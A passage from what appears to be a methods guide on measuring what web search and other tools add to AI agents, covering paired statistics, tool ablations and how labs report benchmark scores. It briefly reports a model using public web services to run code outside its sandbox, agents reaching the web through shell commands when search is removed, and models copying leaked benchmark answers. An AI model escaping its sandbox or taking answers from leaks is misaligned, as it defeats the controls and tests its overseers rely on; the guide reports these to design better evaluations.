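Repeated runs also show how many of the changes between conditions are due to chance. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of 50 research questions, with and without search. Their figures imply that two runs in the same condition would be scored differently on about 13% of the questions. In a 200-question test, that is 26 questions, with about 13 changing from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. Most of the 16 answers that search seemed to spoil in the example above could therefore be noise. This noise doesn't bias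 the 9-point gain, because it is about equal in both directions.

With *n* questions and *K* runs per question in each condition, Miller's formula for the standard error of the gain is:

√((ω² + σ²on ÷ *K* + σ²off ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

ω² is the variance of the true effect between questions, and each σ² is the run-to-run variance in one condition. More runs per question shrink only the σ² terms. With the run-to-run variance that Mustahsan and colleagues measured, four runs per question would narrow the example's interval from about ±7 points to about ±5. Spending the same money on 800 different questions, with one run each, would narrow it to about ±3.4.

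New questions are therefore usually a better buy than new runs, as Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude. Their own experiment used many runs because it was designed to measure consistency. GPT-4o scored 38.2% without search and 63.5% with it, but the 95% interval for the search score was still 52% to 75%. (The search condition also used a different model, `gpt-4o-search-preview`, so the 25-point gain isn't due to search alone.)

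The standard error must be calculated from each question's average score across its repeated runs. Treating all 3,200 runs as independent would give the search score a standard error of about 0.9 points, when the correct figure is about 6.

### Related questions

Questions can also be related. Five questions about the same news article are likely to succeed or fail together, because one good search result may answer them all. They contain less information than five unrelated questions, so the ordinary standard error, which assumes the questions are independent, is too small.

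Clustered standard errors correct for this. Instead of squaring each question's deviation from the average gain, the experimenter first adds up the deviations within each group and then squares the totals:

Clustered standard error = (1 ÷ *n*) × √(sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)²)

If the deviations within a group tend to go in the same direction, they add up to a large total, which makes the clustered standard error large. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

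Suppose the 200 questions in the example came from 40 articles, with five questions each, and the changes for questions from the same article had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the interval would widen to about −1 to 19 points, so the gain would no longer be clearly different from zero. Claims from the same answer and reworded versions of the same question need the same adjustment.

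### How many questions are enough

The number of questions depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, δ. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the effect is really that large:

*n* = 7.85 × (variance of *d*) ÷ δ²

The table assumes, as in the example, that accuracy without search is 51% and that a quarter of the questions change score between single runs. The last column uses the run-to-run variance from Mustahsan and colleagues.

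| True effect | Unpaired, questions per condition | Paired, one run each | Paired, four runs each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 points | 380 | 190 | 110 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 780 | 470 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 2,170 | 1,320 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. A test of 200 questions is enough to detect the large gains that search often brings on recent news, but it will usually miss a loss of 2 or 3 points on questions the model can already answer without search. Finding no significant loss in a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that search is harmless.

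In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests include at least 1,000. Correcting a small error in the example (its assumptions imply a variance of 1/12, not 1/9) would reduce the number to about 730. But the example also assumes that scores don't vary between runs, so testing an agent will usually take many more questions.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on the same 500 tasks takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. Repeated runs can show that one agent really is better on those tasks, but not that it would be better on others, because evidence for that depends on the number of tasks.

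The judge also adds noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools on images, rerunning only the judge on fixed transcripts gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models, while complete reruns of the agents gave 1.21 and 0.70. Three runs are too few for precise figures, but the judge seems to add about as much noise as the agent in this test. Scoring each answer several times reduces the judge's noise without rerunning the agent.

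### Testing many models

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. With seven models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. In one public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, corrected for the number of comparisons.

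This correction matters for DeepSeek's serious errors, which rose from 23 to 42 plans with search. A test that treats the two conditions as independent gives a p-value of about 0.012. That would be significant if DeepSeek were the only model tested, but with seven models the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.007. Both conditions used the same 300 tasks, so a paired test might still give a p-value below the threshold, but the published totals don't show which plans changed. Across all seven models, serious errors rose only from 5.9% to 6.5% of plans. The DeepSeek result is a good reason to repeat the test with that model, but it doesn't show that search generally causes serious errors.

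Pairing also matters for interpreting the five models whose total scores did not change significantly. Liu and colleagues report using the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as independent. A paired test would have been more likely to detect small differences. But most of the changes were under 0.3 points out of 30, so a large benefit is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

### What the estimation study supports

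*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare the error with search to the error without it on each question. The test ranks these changes by size, then compares the total rank of the improvements with that of the losses. Unlike an average, the result isn't dominated by a few enormous errors.

Search improved the estimate in only 39.8% of comparisons, which is the overall loss mentioned earlier (p = 0.009). This shows only that, for these four models and this mix of questions, having search available hurt more often than it helped. The p-value is probably somewhat too small, because the four models answered many of the same questions, so their results are related. The result also doesn't mean that search harmed every model. Correcting for four models lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125. Gemini Pro's loss is significant at that threshold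 (p = 0.006), but Claude Sonnet's narrowly misses it (p = 0.017).

With search, GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but the p-value for this drop is 0.21. Search improved its estimate on 21 of 32 questions. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 48% to 80%, so search could be slightly harmful to GPT-5.2 or very helpful. The result therefore shows neither that search helps this model nor that it makes no difference.

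The comparison included 32 of a possible 100 questions. The other 68 probably dropped out because GPT-5.2 gave no usable estimate in at least one condition, so the result may apply only to questions it answered both times. If search improves about 66% of its estimates, a simple count of wins and losses would need about 80 matched questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

The researchers suggest that search helps models with gaps in their knowledge and disrupts models that are already accurate. That may be true, but a significant loss for one model and a non-significant gain for another don't establish it. Testing it requires calculating the difference between search's effects on the two models, with its own confidence interval, on questions that both models answered with and without search.

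## Remove one tool from a system with several

Many agents can run code, read files or query a database as well as search the web. What search adds to such an agent depends on its other tools. Adding search to an agent with no tools and removing it from an agent with several can therefore give very different estimates of its effect, even with the same model and questions.

In this invented example, an agent answers the same 100 questions with every combination of search and code execution:

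| | Without code | With code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without search | 40% | 52% |
| With search | 55% | 58% |

Search adds 15 points to the agent with no tools (55 − 40) but only 6 to the agent that already has code (58 − 52). Code adds 12 points on its own and 3 on top of search. Each tool is worth less when the other is present because the agent can answer some questions with either one. For example, it could find out which day of the week July 4, 1776 was by searching or by calculating. These counts would produce the table exactly:

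- 40 questions need no tool.
- 9 need a tool, but either one will do.
- 6 need search.
- 3 need code.
- 42 remain unsolved.

The interaction measures how far the combined effect of the tools differs from the sum of their separate effects:

Interaction = both − search only − code only + neither = 58 − 55 − 52 + 40 = −9

A negative interaction means the tools partly replace each other. A positive interaction means they work better together, as when the agent has to look up an exchange rate and then calculate with it. Both effects can occur in the same test, and the totals show only the net result. For example, if either tool alone solves 11 questions and another 2 require both tools, the interaction is −9. The scores for each question help to distinguish the two effects.

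Testing every combination like this is called a factorial design. The same four conditions measure the effects of both tools, but the interaction is harder to estimate precisely than either effect because its estimate includes the noise of four runs instead of two. If the noise is similar in each condition, detecting an interaction takes roughly twice as many questions as detecting one tool's effect of the same size.

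### Which number to use

A developer deciding whether to add search to a model with no tools should use the 15-point difference, while one deciding whether to keep paying for search in an agent that also runs code should use the 6-point difference.

An ablation that removes one tool at a time from the full system measures only what each tool adds when the others are already present, and these figures can't be summed to get the tools' combined effect. Removing search lowers the score by 6 points and removing code lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by 18.

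To divide the 18 points between the tools, average each tool's contribution over both orders:

- Search: (15 + 6) ÷ 2 = 10.5
- Code: (12 + 3) ÷ 2 = 7.5

These averages are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised them for games with several players. They always add up to the total gain, so they are useful for ranking tools or dividing credit among them. They are less useful for deciding whether to switch a tool on or off, because no agent in the example gains or loses 10.5 points when search is added or removed.

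### Five components and 32 combinations

The number of combinations doubles with each added component. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, each a block of instructions in the prompt. One block defines a search tool, and the others tell the model to plan, keep notes, structure its reasoning or evaluate its own progress. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 HotpotQA questions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for matching words. The model scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the published scores.

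| Component | Added to the bare model | Added last | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

With two tools, the Shapley value is halfway between the effects of adding a tool first and last. With five, it can fall outside that range because it also averages in the effects of adding the tool to the combinations in between. Structured reasoning raised the score when added first or last, but lowered it by 0.067 when added to a system with only tool use. Its Shapley value is therefore lower than its effect when added either first or last.

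Chance probably explains why memory seems to help the bare model but harm the full system. In the single run behind the table, the system with everything except memory scored 0.254, one of the highest scores. When Liu repeated some of the combinations ten times, that system averaged 0.170 and the full system averaged 0.177. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193 (p = 0.008), which is a more reliable result.

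The large value of tool use (+0.177) is also too high as a measure of search, because the tool block contains the command for submitting an answer. Part of the value comes from being able to submit an answer at all.

Interactions between components can also change with the model. Adding reflection to tool use raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score by 0.072, though Liu ran that test only once. For Claude Haiku 4.5, adding all four other components to tool use raised the score only from 0.396 to 0.398.

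Ten tools have 1,024 combinations, too many to test on most budgets. *AgentSHAP* (2025) instead estimates Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. A cheaper plan is to test the bare model, the full system, each tool alone, and the full system with one tool removed at a time. For ten tools that takes 22 conditions, and it measures each tool's effect when it is added first and when it is added last.

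### Document search and document reading

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) measured how two parts of a document-reading system combine. The benchmark has 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, a collection of 89,000 pages. Agents received either the whole collection or only the pages needed for each question, as either the original PDFs or text extracted from them with software made by Databricks, which also made the benchmark. Neither part is a tool that the agent calls, but the calculation is the same as for tools.

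| Agent | PDFs, whole collection | Text, whole collection | PDFs, right pages | Text, right pages | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% | −9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% | −3.8 |

The extracted text added 20.3 points to GPT-5.4's score when it had the whole collection, but 10.5 when it already had the right pages. This is likely because text is easier both to search and to read, and an agent that already has the right pages only needs to read them. For Opus, the text added 6.0 points in both cases, so its gains from the text and from having the right pages add up.

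GPT-5.4's interaction amounts to 13 questions, and some of it could be due to chance. If these agents vary from run to run as much as the ones Mustahsan and colleagues tested, that variation alone would give the interaction a standard error of about 4.4 points.

Web search might add more for an agent that has the bulletins than for one that doesn't, because about 22% of the questions combine the bulletins with an outside figure, such as a historical exchange rate. In a single call without the bulletins, GPT-5.4 answered fewer than 1% of the questions from memory and 11.3% with web search. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues didn't report a test of the document agents without web search, so it's unknown how much search added to those agents' scores.

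*ProfBench* (2025) measured how well web search replaces supplied documents on professional tasks. Removing the documents lowered the scores of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, by 9.4 to 11.9 points. Adding web search recovered 4.1 to 7.0 points, but the models read 4 to 12 times as much text as the documents contained. *ProfBench* didn't test the models with both documents and search, so these results can't show what search adds when the documents are present.

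### Other ways to reach the web

An agent may still be able to reach the web after its search tool is removed. If it has a shell, it can download pages with a program such as `curl`, and if it has Python, it can query a search engine. Another tool's definition may even include instructions to do this. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the description of the page-fetching tool includes an instruction to use `curl` in the shell when the model needs a file's raw bytes.

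Suppose that the agent in the first example uses code to reach the web when it has no search tool, and that this raises its score without search from 52% to 56%. Search now seems to add 2 points instead of 6, although the search tool hasn't changed. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the experimenter wants to measure:

| Can code reach the web? | What the comparison measures |
| --- | --- |
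| In both conditions | What the search tool adds for an agent that can also reach the web through code |
| In neither condition | What the search tool adds when it is the only route to the web |
| Only when search is on | What all web access adds, including access through code |

Blocking the network at the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs, closes the other routes. Telling the agent not to go online isn't enough. A provider's built-in search usually runs on the provider's own servers, so it and the sandbox's network access have to be turned off separately.

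Blocking the network also stops the agent from installing software, which could make the code tool less useful. Installing the packages it is likely to need beforehand avoids this. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues did this for their PDF agents to save time. In pilot runs, the agents often spent hours on a question, mostly installing PDF software.

Before the main run, evaluators can put a page containing a random string on a server they control and ask the agent without search to report the string. If it succeeds, it can still reach the web another way. After the main run, they can check the network log for outgoing requests and the tool log for commands that download anything. *Claw-Eval* (2026), which offers a shell alongside its web tools, records every tool call outside the sandbox, where the agent can't see the record.

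Other tools can overlap in the same way. The custom agent in *OfficeQA Pro* had separate tools for searching files and running Python, so the researchers stopped Python from scanning the document folder. Otherwise, an agent without file search could have written its own search in Python. A browser can replace a search tool, but it also adds other abilities. In *EverydayBench* (2026), agents that could operate a computer sorted and filtered web pages and changed site preferences.

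### Coding agents with one tool

Coding agents show how completely one tool can replace several others. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, compared three sets of tools:

- the agent's usual tools, including ones for reading and editing files;
- a shell and some tools for reading files, but none for editing them;
- a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands.

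The two agents tested were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench, three times with each set of tools. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in success rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 |
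| Computing | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 |
| Software repair | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 |
| Software repair | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 |

None of the changes in success rate is significant. The agents need to edit files to repair software, but without the editing tools they can do it through Python or a shell. An ablation that measured only success would therefore show that the editing tools add almost nothing.

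The effect on cost depends on both the tasks and the agent. Claude Code's 14% cost increase on software repair could be chance (p = 0.12), so the study doesn't establish that the restriction ever raises costs. But the agents clearly responded differently, since the restriction lowered Codex's cost on 76 of the 100 repair tasks and Claude Code's on only 44.

The logs show likely reasons for this. Claude Code had to write a script for each edit instead of making a short call to its editing tool, and it produced 40% more output tokens on the repair tasks. Codex combined several lookups in one script and returned less text from the longest lookups, which cut its input tokens by 25%. On the 49 repair tasks that Claude Code usually solved with every set of tools, its cost rose by only 4%, so most of the extra cost came from tasks it solved less reliably.

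Yang and colleagues couldn't switch off Codex's editing tool, so they told it in the prompt not to use the tool. In the logs they checked, Codex used it 344 times with its usual tools, 7 times with the shell set and 4 times with the single tool. Codex evidently followed the instruction, but the instruction is another difference between the conditions. The count also includes only calls to the editing tool, so it would miss the same edit made through a shell. Similarly, a search ablation that counted only search calls would miss searches made through other tools.

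Special tools can also become less useful as models improve. Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that special coding tools raised an agent's SWE-bench score by 10.7 points compared with a plain shell. A later agent with only a shell solved over 74% of a checked subset of the benchmark. The models and harnesses differ, so these results don't directly measure how much the tools' value changed, but they are a good reason to repeat an old ablation before relying on it.

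### Switching a tool off or training without it

The comparisons so far change a finished model's tools at run time. A developer can also train one model with a tool and another without it, which answers a different question. In this invented example, two copies of a model receive different training:

| | Search off | Search on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without search | 38% | 50% |
| Trained with search | 30% | 60% |

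Switching search off in the model trained with it lowers its score by 30 points. But a developer who gave up search altogether could train a model without it instead, and would then lose only 22 points (60 − 38). The other 8 points of the drop come from taking away a tool that the model had learned to rely on.

*MTA-Agent* (2026) illustrates how strong this reliance can become. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, raised the share of cases where its model searched the web from 72% to 99%, and the average number of turns from 2.27 to 4.28. A model trained this way has had little practice answering without search.

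Training can also improve a model's answers without the tool. With search off, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 89.00% on MedQA, compared with 83.58% for its base model. If the example's search-trained model scored 42% without search, switching search off would lower its score by only 18 points, understating the 22-point loss.

Practice with one set of tools can carry over to another. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained a model only on software tasks, yet the model made more searches and scored higher than its base model on BrowseComp-Plus.

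These possibilities make a trained agent's score without tools hard to interpret on its own. For example, the *REDSearcher* agent could score low without tools because its base model had less knowledge or because training made it depend more on search. Testing the base model without tools would help distinguish these explanations.

### What GRASP's ablation measures

In *GRASP*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer HotpotQA questions with three tools. Semantic search finds sentences with a similar meaning to the query, keyword search finds sentences that share its words, and a reading tool opens the paragraph a sentence came from. For the ablation, they trained a new agent without each tool in turn, listing only the other two in the prompt and changing the rewards to match. The scores are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

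| Agent | Exact match | Change (points) | What else changed in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three tools | 51.0% | | |
| Without keyword search | 49.8% | −1.2 | No reward for finding evidence with both kinds of search |
| Without semantic search | 43.8% | −7.2 | No reward for finding evidence with both kinds of search |
| Without the reading tool | 38.8% | −12.2 | No reward for opening the right paragraphs; searches return whole paragraphs |

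Changing the prompt and the rewards to fit the remaining tools was sensible, but it means the systems being compared differ in how they were trained as well as in which tools they have. We therefore can't tell from the score alone how much of a drop comes from the missing tool.

This matters most for the reading tool. Without it, the agent can still read paragraphs, because its searches return them automatically, but it can't choose when to read more. It also loses the reward for opening the right paragraphs, which was worth up to 0.7 out of a maximum total of 2.0 and relied on labels identifying those paragraphs. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the 12-point drop to the longer search results, which they say led to less focused queries. That may be right, but the agent also received much less guidance during training about which paragraphs mattered.

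Another training run that kept all three tools and removed only the reading reward could help separate these causes. If that agent scored 45%, the missing reward could explain about half of the drop.

The 1.2-point drop without keyword search is too small to support the claim that both kinds of search help. It amounts to 6 answers on a test of 500 questions. Two training runs with the same tools might easily differ by that much, and Gandhi and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

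Training made a much larger difference than any one tool. With the same prompt and all three tools, the untrained model scored 17%, less than half the score of the weakest trained agent.

The ablation also doesn't show how the finished agent would perform if keyword search failed. The agent trained without keyword search could learn to rely on the other tools. The full agent often searched by meaning, read a paragraph and then used a name from it in a keyword search, so losing that tool after training could lower its score by more than 1.2 points. Measuring that drop would require switching keyword search off at run time, without retraining.

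## Report the comparison and read other people's

AI companies often publish two scores for one benchmark, labeled "with tools" and "no tools". How closely the gap between them approximates an ablation depends on what else the company changed between the two runs.

### What laboratories publish

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a useful example because several companies report it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores with and without tools, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, gives only a score with tools.

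| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without tools | 60.9% | Not given |
| With tools | 65.0% | 57.2% |
| Which tools | Web search, page fetching, code execution, and code that calls the other tools | Not listed |
| Blocked sites | Published list | Not stated |
| Prompts | Not published | Not published |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum in both conditions | Whichever level scored best |
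| Token budget | 1 million in both conditions | Not stated |

Apart from the unpublished prompts, Anthropic's two conditions seem well matched. The gain of 4.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance. HLE has 2,500 questions, and even the unpaired formula, which overstates the uncertainty, gives an interval of about 1.4 to 6.8 points. But the gain reflects the whole set of tools, and code execution may have helped more than search on questions that need calculation.

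Anthropic took unusual care to guard against leaks. Its blocklist covers sites known to discuss HLE, along with web archives, a translation service and code search engines, presumably because these can serve copies of blocked pages. The fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic added this limit after finding that a model could use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox. Another Claude model then reviewed every transcript, and Anthropic marked answers wrong if it had confirmed that the model took them from an HLE-specific source.

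That last rule can slightly understate what the tools add. Fable 5.1 answers about 61% of HLE questions without tools, so it would probably have got some of the leaked questions right anyway. If leaks affected 1% of the questions (an invented figure), marking them all wrong could lower the measured gain by about 0.6 points. Rerunning those questions with the leaking pages blocked would avoid this.

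OpenAI's single score can't show what tools add to GPT-6 Astra. Astra's 7.8-point deficit to Fable 5.1 doesn't show that Astra is worse at searching either, because it could have recalled fewer answers or had weaker tools. The best score across several effort levels also tends to be slightly too high, because the scores are noisy. A company that picked the best score both with and without tools might also end up comparing high effort with tools to medium effort without them.

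Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is even harder to compare with these two. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, ranks the model first on HLE-Diamond in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). HLE-Diamond is a separately named version of the exam, so its scores shouldn't go in the same column as the others.

The word "tools" can also mean quite different things from one row of a table to the next. On Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, tools raised Fable 5.1's score from 42.6% to 86.2%. Those tools were an image cropper and a container for running code, and did not include web search. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 recent research problems, tools raised the score of Mythos 5.1 (the same model with fewer safeguards) from 91.33% to 93.88%, or 5 more right answers in 196 attempts.

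### Reading Grok 4's three scores

In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on HLE without tools and 38.6% with them, and that Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. Wang and colleagues describe the Heavy score as nearly double the 25.4%, and cite it as an example of what web access can do.

Only the first step, a gain of 13.2 points, compares results with and without tools. xAI's tools included Python, so even this gain doesn't isolate the effect of search. The second step adds 5.8 points by switching to Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same question and combines their work. It therefore also uses much more computation. Attributing the full 19 points to tools would overstate their measured effect by almost half.

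A fourth score, for Grok 4 Heavy without tools, would show how the effects of adding tools and running several agents combine. If Heavy scored 30% without tools, adding them would raise its score by 14.4 points. If it scored 38%, tools would add only 6.4 points, and running several agents would already provide much of the gain that tools give.

Rankings often omit the labels needed to notice this. For example, *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online results table from There's AI For That, lists Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.4% each. The conditions column has "CoT" (chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning) for both, with no mention of tools or multiple agents. A reader could easily conclude that the two models are equally good.

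By 2026 these scores were out of date. Fable 5.1 scores 16.5 points higher without tools than Grok 4 Heavy did with them, and in November Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Tools also add less to Fable 5.1's score (4.1 points) than they did to Grok 4's (13.2). The smaller gain may mean that search matters less to newer models on this exam, but the tools and the harness also changed, and a model that starts higher has less to gain.

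The same problem arises within one company. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. In the run with tools, the model could summarize its context every 50,000 tokens and continue up to 3 million tokens in total. The summary doesn't mention the same allowance for the run without tools, so some of the 7.9-point gain may have come from a larger budget. If it did, the gain is a poor baseline for the 4.1 points that Fable 5.1 gained under equal caps.

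### What to report

A reader can resolve most of these doubts if the report includes the following:

- *Prompts.* Give the full text of both conditions, including the tool definition and any instructions about searching.
- *Model.* Give the exact version, the reasoning effort, the token limits and the dates of the runs.
- *Search tool.* Name the provider and version, and give the number of results per query, the location setting, the blocked sites and any other tools that came with it. Say whether the pages were live or cached.
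- *Tool use.* Give the share of questions on which the model called the tool.
- *The paired difference.* Put the interval on the difference itself. In the comparison by Amani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's factuality interval was 3.22 to 3.35 with search and 3.33 to 3.49 without. The two ranges overlap, so a reader might see no difference, but the paired test found a significant one.
- *Results by question type.* Separate at least the questions the model can answer from memory from those it can't.
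- *Leak check.* Say what counted as a leak, how many questions had one, and what happened to the gain after the correction.
- *Failures.* Count refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers in each condition, and give the scoring rule.
- *Cost.* Give the cost per question in both conditions. Anthropic plots HLE accuracy against cost at each effort level, with and without tools, so readers can check whether spending the same money on more reasoning would have helped as much.
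- *Logs.* Release the queries, addresses, retrieved text and answers. Han and colleagues published their complete logs, which lets others look for leaks that they missed. Open logs also put the questions and answers on the web, where the next agent may find them, so a private benchmark should share them only with auditors.

Failures can change a score more than the tool does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions in an outside test. That is more than twice the gain its successor got from tools. The model ranked at or near the top of several tests when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but fell significantly where testers scored refusals as failures.

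Most of the list fits in one paragraph, with the prompts and logs in an appendix. All the names and numbers in this example are invented:

> We tested Example-2 (version of September 3, 2026, high effort, 50,000-token limit) on 500 questions from October 5 to 7, alternating the conditions question by question. The search condition used Provider X's live search with ten results per query and a US location. The prompts differed only in the tool definition. Accuracy was 62.0% without search and 83.4% with it, a paired gain of 21.4 points (95% interval 17.0 to 25.8). On 200 questions about recent events, the gain was 55 points (47 to 63), and the model searched on 95% of them. On 300 questions about established facts, accuracy fell by 1 point (interval from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 2.4), and the model searched on 18% of them. Six runs with search and one without timed out, and we scored them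 as wrong. We found pages with leaked answers to seven questions. When we reran those questions with the pages blocked, the overall gain fell to 20.8 points. Search raised the total cost from $2.00 to $15.50.

The cost figures imply about 13 cents for each additional right answer, nearly all of them about recent events.

### What common claims need

| Claim | Evidence that often accompanies it | What it would need |
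| --- | --- | --- |
| "Search makes the model more accurate" | A higher score with several tools on | The same model and harness with only search changed, a paired interval above zero, a leak check, and results by question type |
| "This model searches better" | A higher final score with tools | The same search tool and limits for both models, questions neither can answer from memory, and an interval for the difference between them |
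| "Search makes the model less safe" | A search agent refuses less often than a bare model | The same agent with search disabled, a check that the answers are harmful, and harmless requests to show whether the agent is just refusing less of everything |
| "The tool is useless" | A difference that isn't statistically significant | An interval that excludes any gain worth having, questions that need the tool, and proof that the model called it and that it worked |
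| "Users will get this gain" | A test through the API | Questions sampled from real use, and a check in the product itself |

The claim that the tool is useless is the hardest of these to support. If the model seldom called the tool, it is worth adding a run that forces it to. Even if the interval excludes a useful gain, the result applies only to the questions, model and settings tested.

The claim that one model searches better than another is more often unsupported in practice, because neither the final score nor the gain over the closed-book score separates how well a model searches from how much it remembers.

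### The product or a common harness

Evaluators disagree about which harness to use when comparing models. Some test each model with the software and settings its maker ships, while others put every model in the same simple harness. A sharp recent dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that models have to work out without instructions. The games don't involve search, but the dispute shows how much the choice of harness can matter.

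OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the case for testing a model with the settings used in its product. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, as it does in ChatGPT, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features, and argues that a test without them doesn't match real use.

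OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the benchmark's owner found that the settings matter too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the newer model's results in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Common harness | OpenAI's features enabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

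ARC Prize still defends the common harness. The harness gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game, and lets the model decide what to write in its notes. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to work under those conditions. The shared interface also prevents a company from gaining an advantage by building better software around a weaker model. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which seems the right policy.

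Mixing the two is worse than choosing either. After Astra's launch, many reports, including TNW's, compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the common harness and Astra's didn't. Astra scored 62.7% in the common harness, so about 40% of the reported gap came from switching harnesses. The remaining 55 points are still a very large improvement.

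Testing models in a common harness doesn't fully isolate the effect of the model, because the same interface can suit one model and handicap another. It supports only a claim such as "model A scores higher than model B in this harness". If the models rank in the same order in two or three quite different harnesses, the ranking is probably due to the models themselves.

A comparison of two products can help a buyer choose between them, but it doesn't show why one scored higher. In Artificial Analysis' coding index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 in Google's Antigravity CLI. A developer choosing between these two set-ups can use that result directly. But the 3-point difference could come from the models, the programs they ran in or the effort settings, since Claude ran at maximum effort and Gemini at high.

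Even one paragraph of instructions can matter when two scores are close. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that fails any change outside the task's scope, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message similar to one in its Codex product, telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup. Anthropic found that a brevity instruction reduced such changes by Fable 5.1, but reported the model's scores without one. Astra got 64.5% and Fable 5.1 got 63.6%. Both companies disclosed their choices, and both choices are defensible, but the 0.9-point difference is not evidence that Astra is the better model.

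A search ablation can use either kind of harness, as long as both conditions share it, but the choice can change the result. In the table above, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the common harness, which suggests that more reasoning helps a lot, but only 0.6 with OpenAI's features enabled, where the scores had almost no room to rise. The effect of search could also depend on the harness, for instance if one discards earlier search results and another keeps them. The product's harness is therefore the better default when the result is meant for the product's users, and a common harness is better for comparing how much different models gain from the same tool.

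### From the API to the chat product

Most published ablations use an API because it lets the experimenter control the settings. OpenAI warns that its scores, measured through the API or in its research environment, may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and available tools differ.

For search, the differences between a chat product and its API may be more than slight. In the chat conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time. Through the API, only GPT-5.3-chat sent several at once. Grok and DeepSeek therefore searched differently through the API than in the chat products, perhaps because the products include instructions that the API leaves out.

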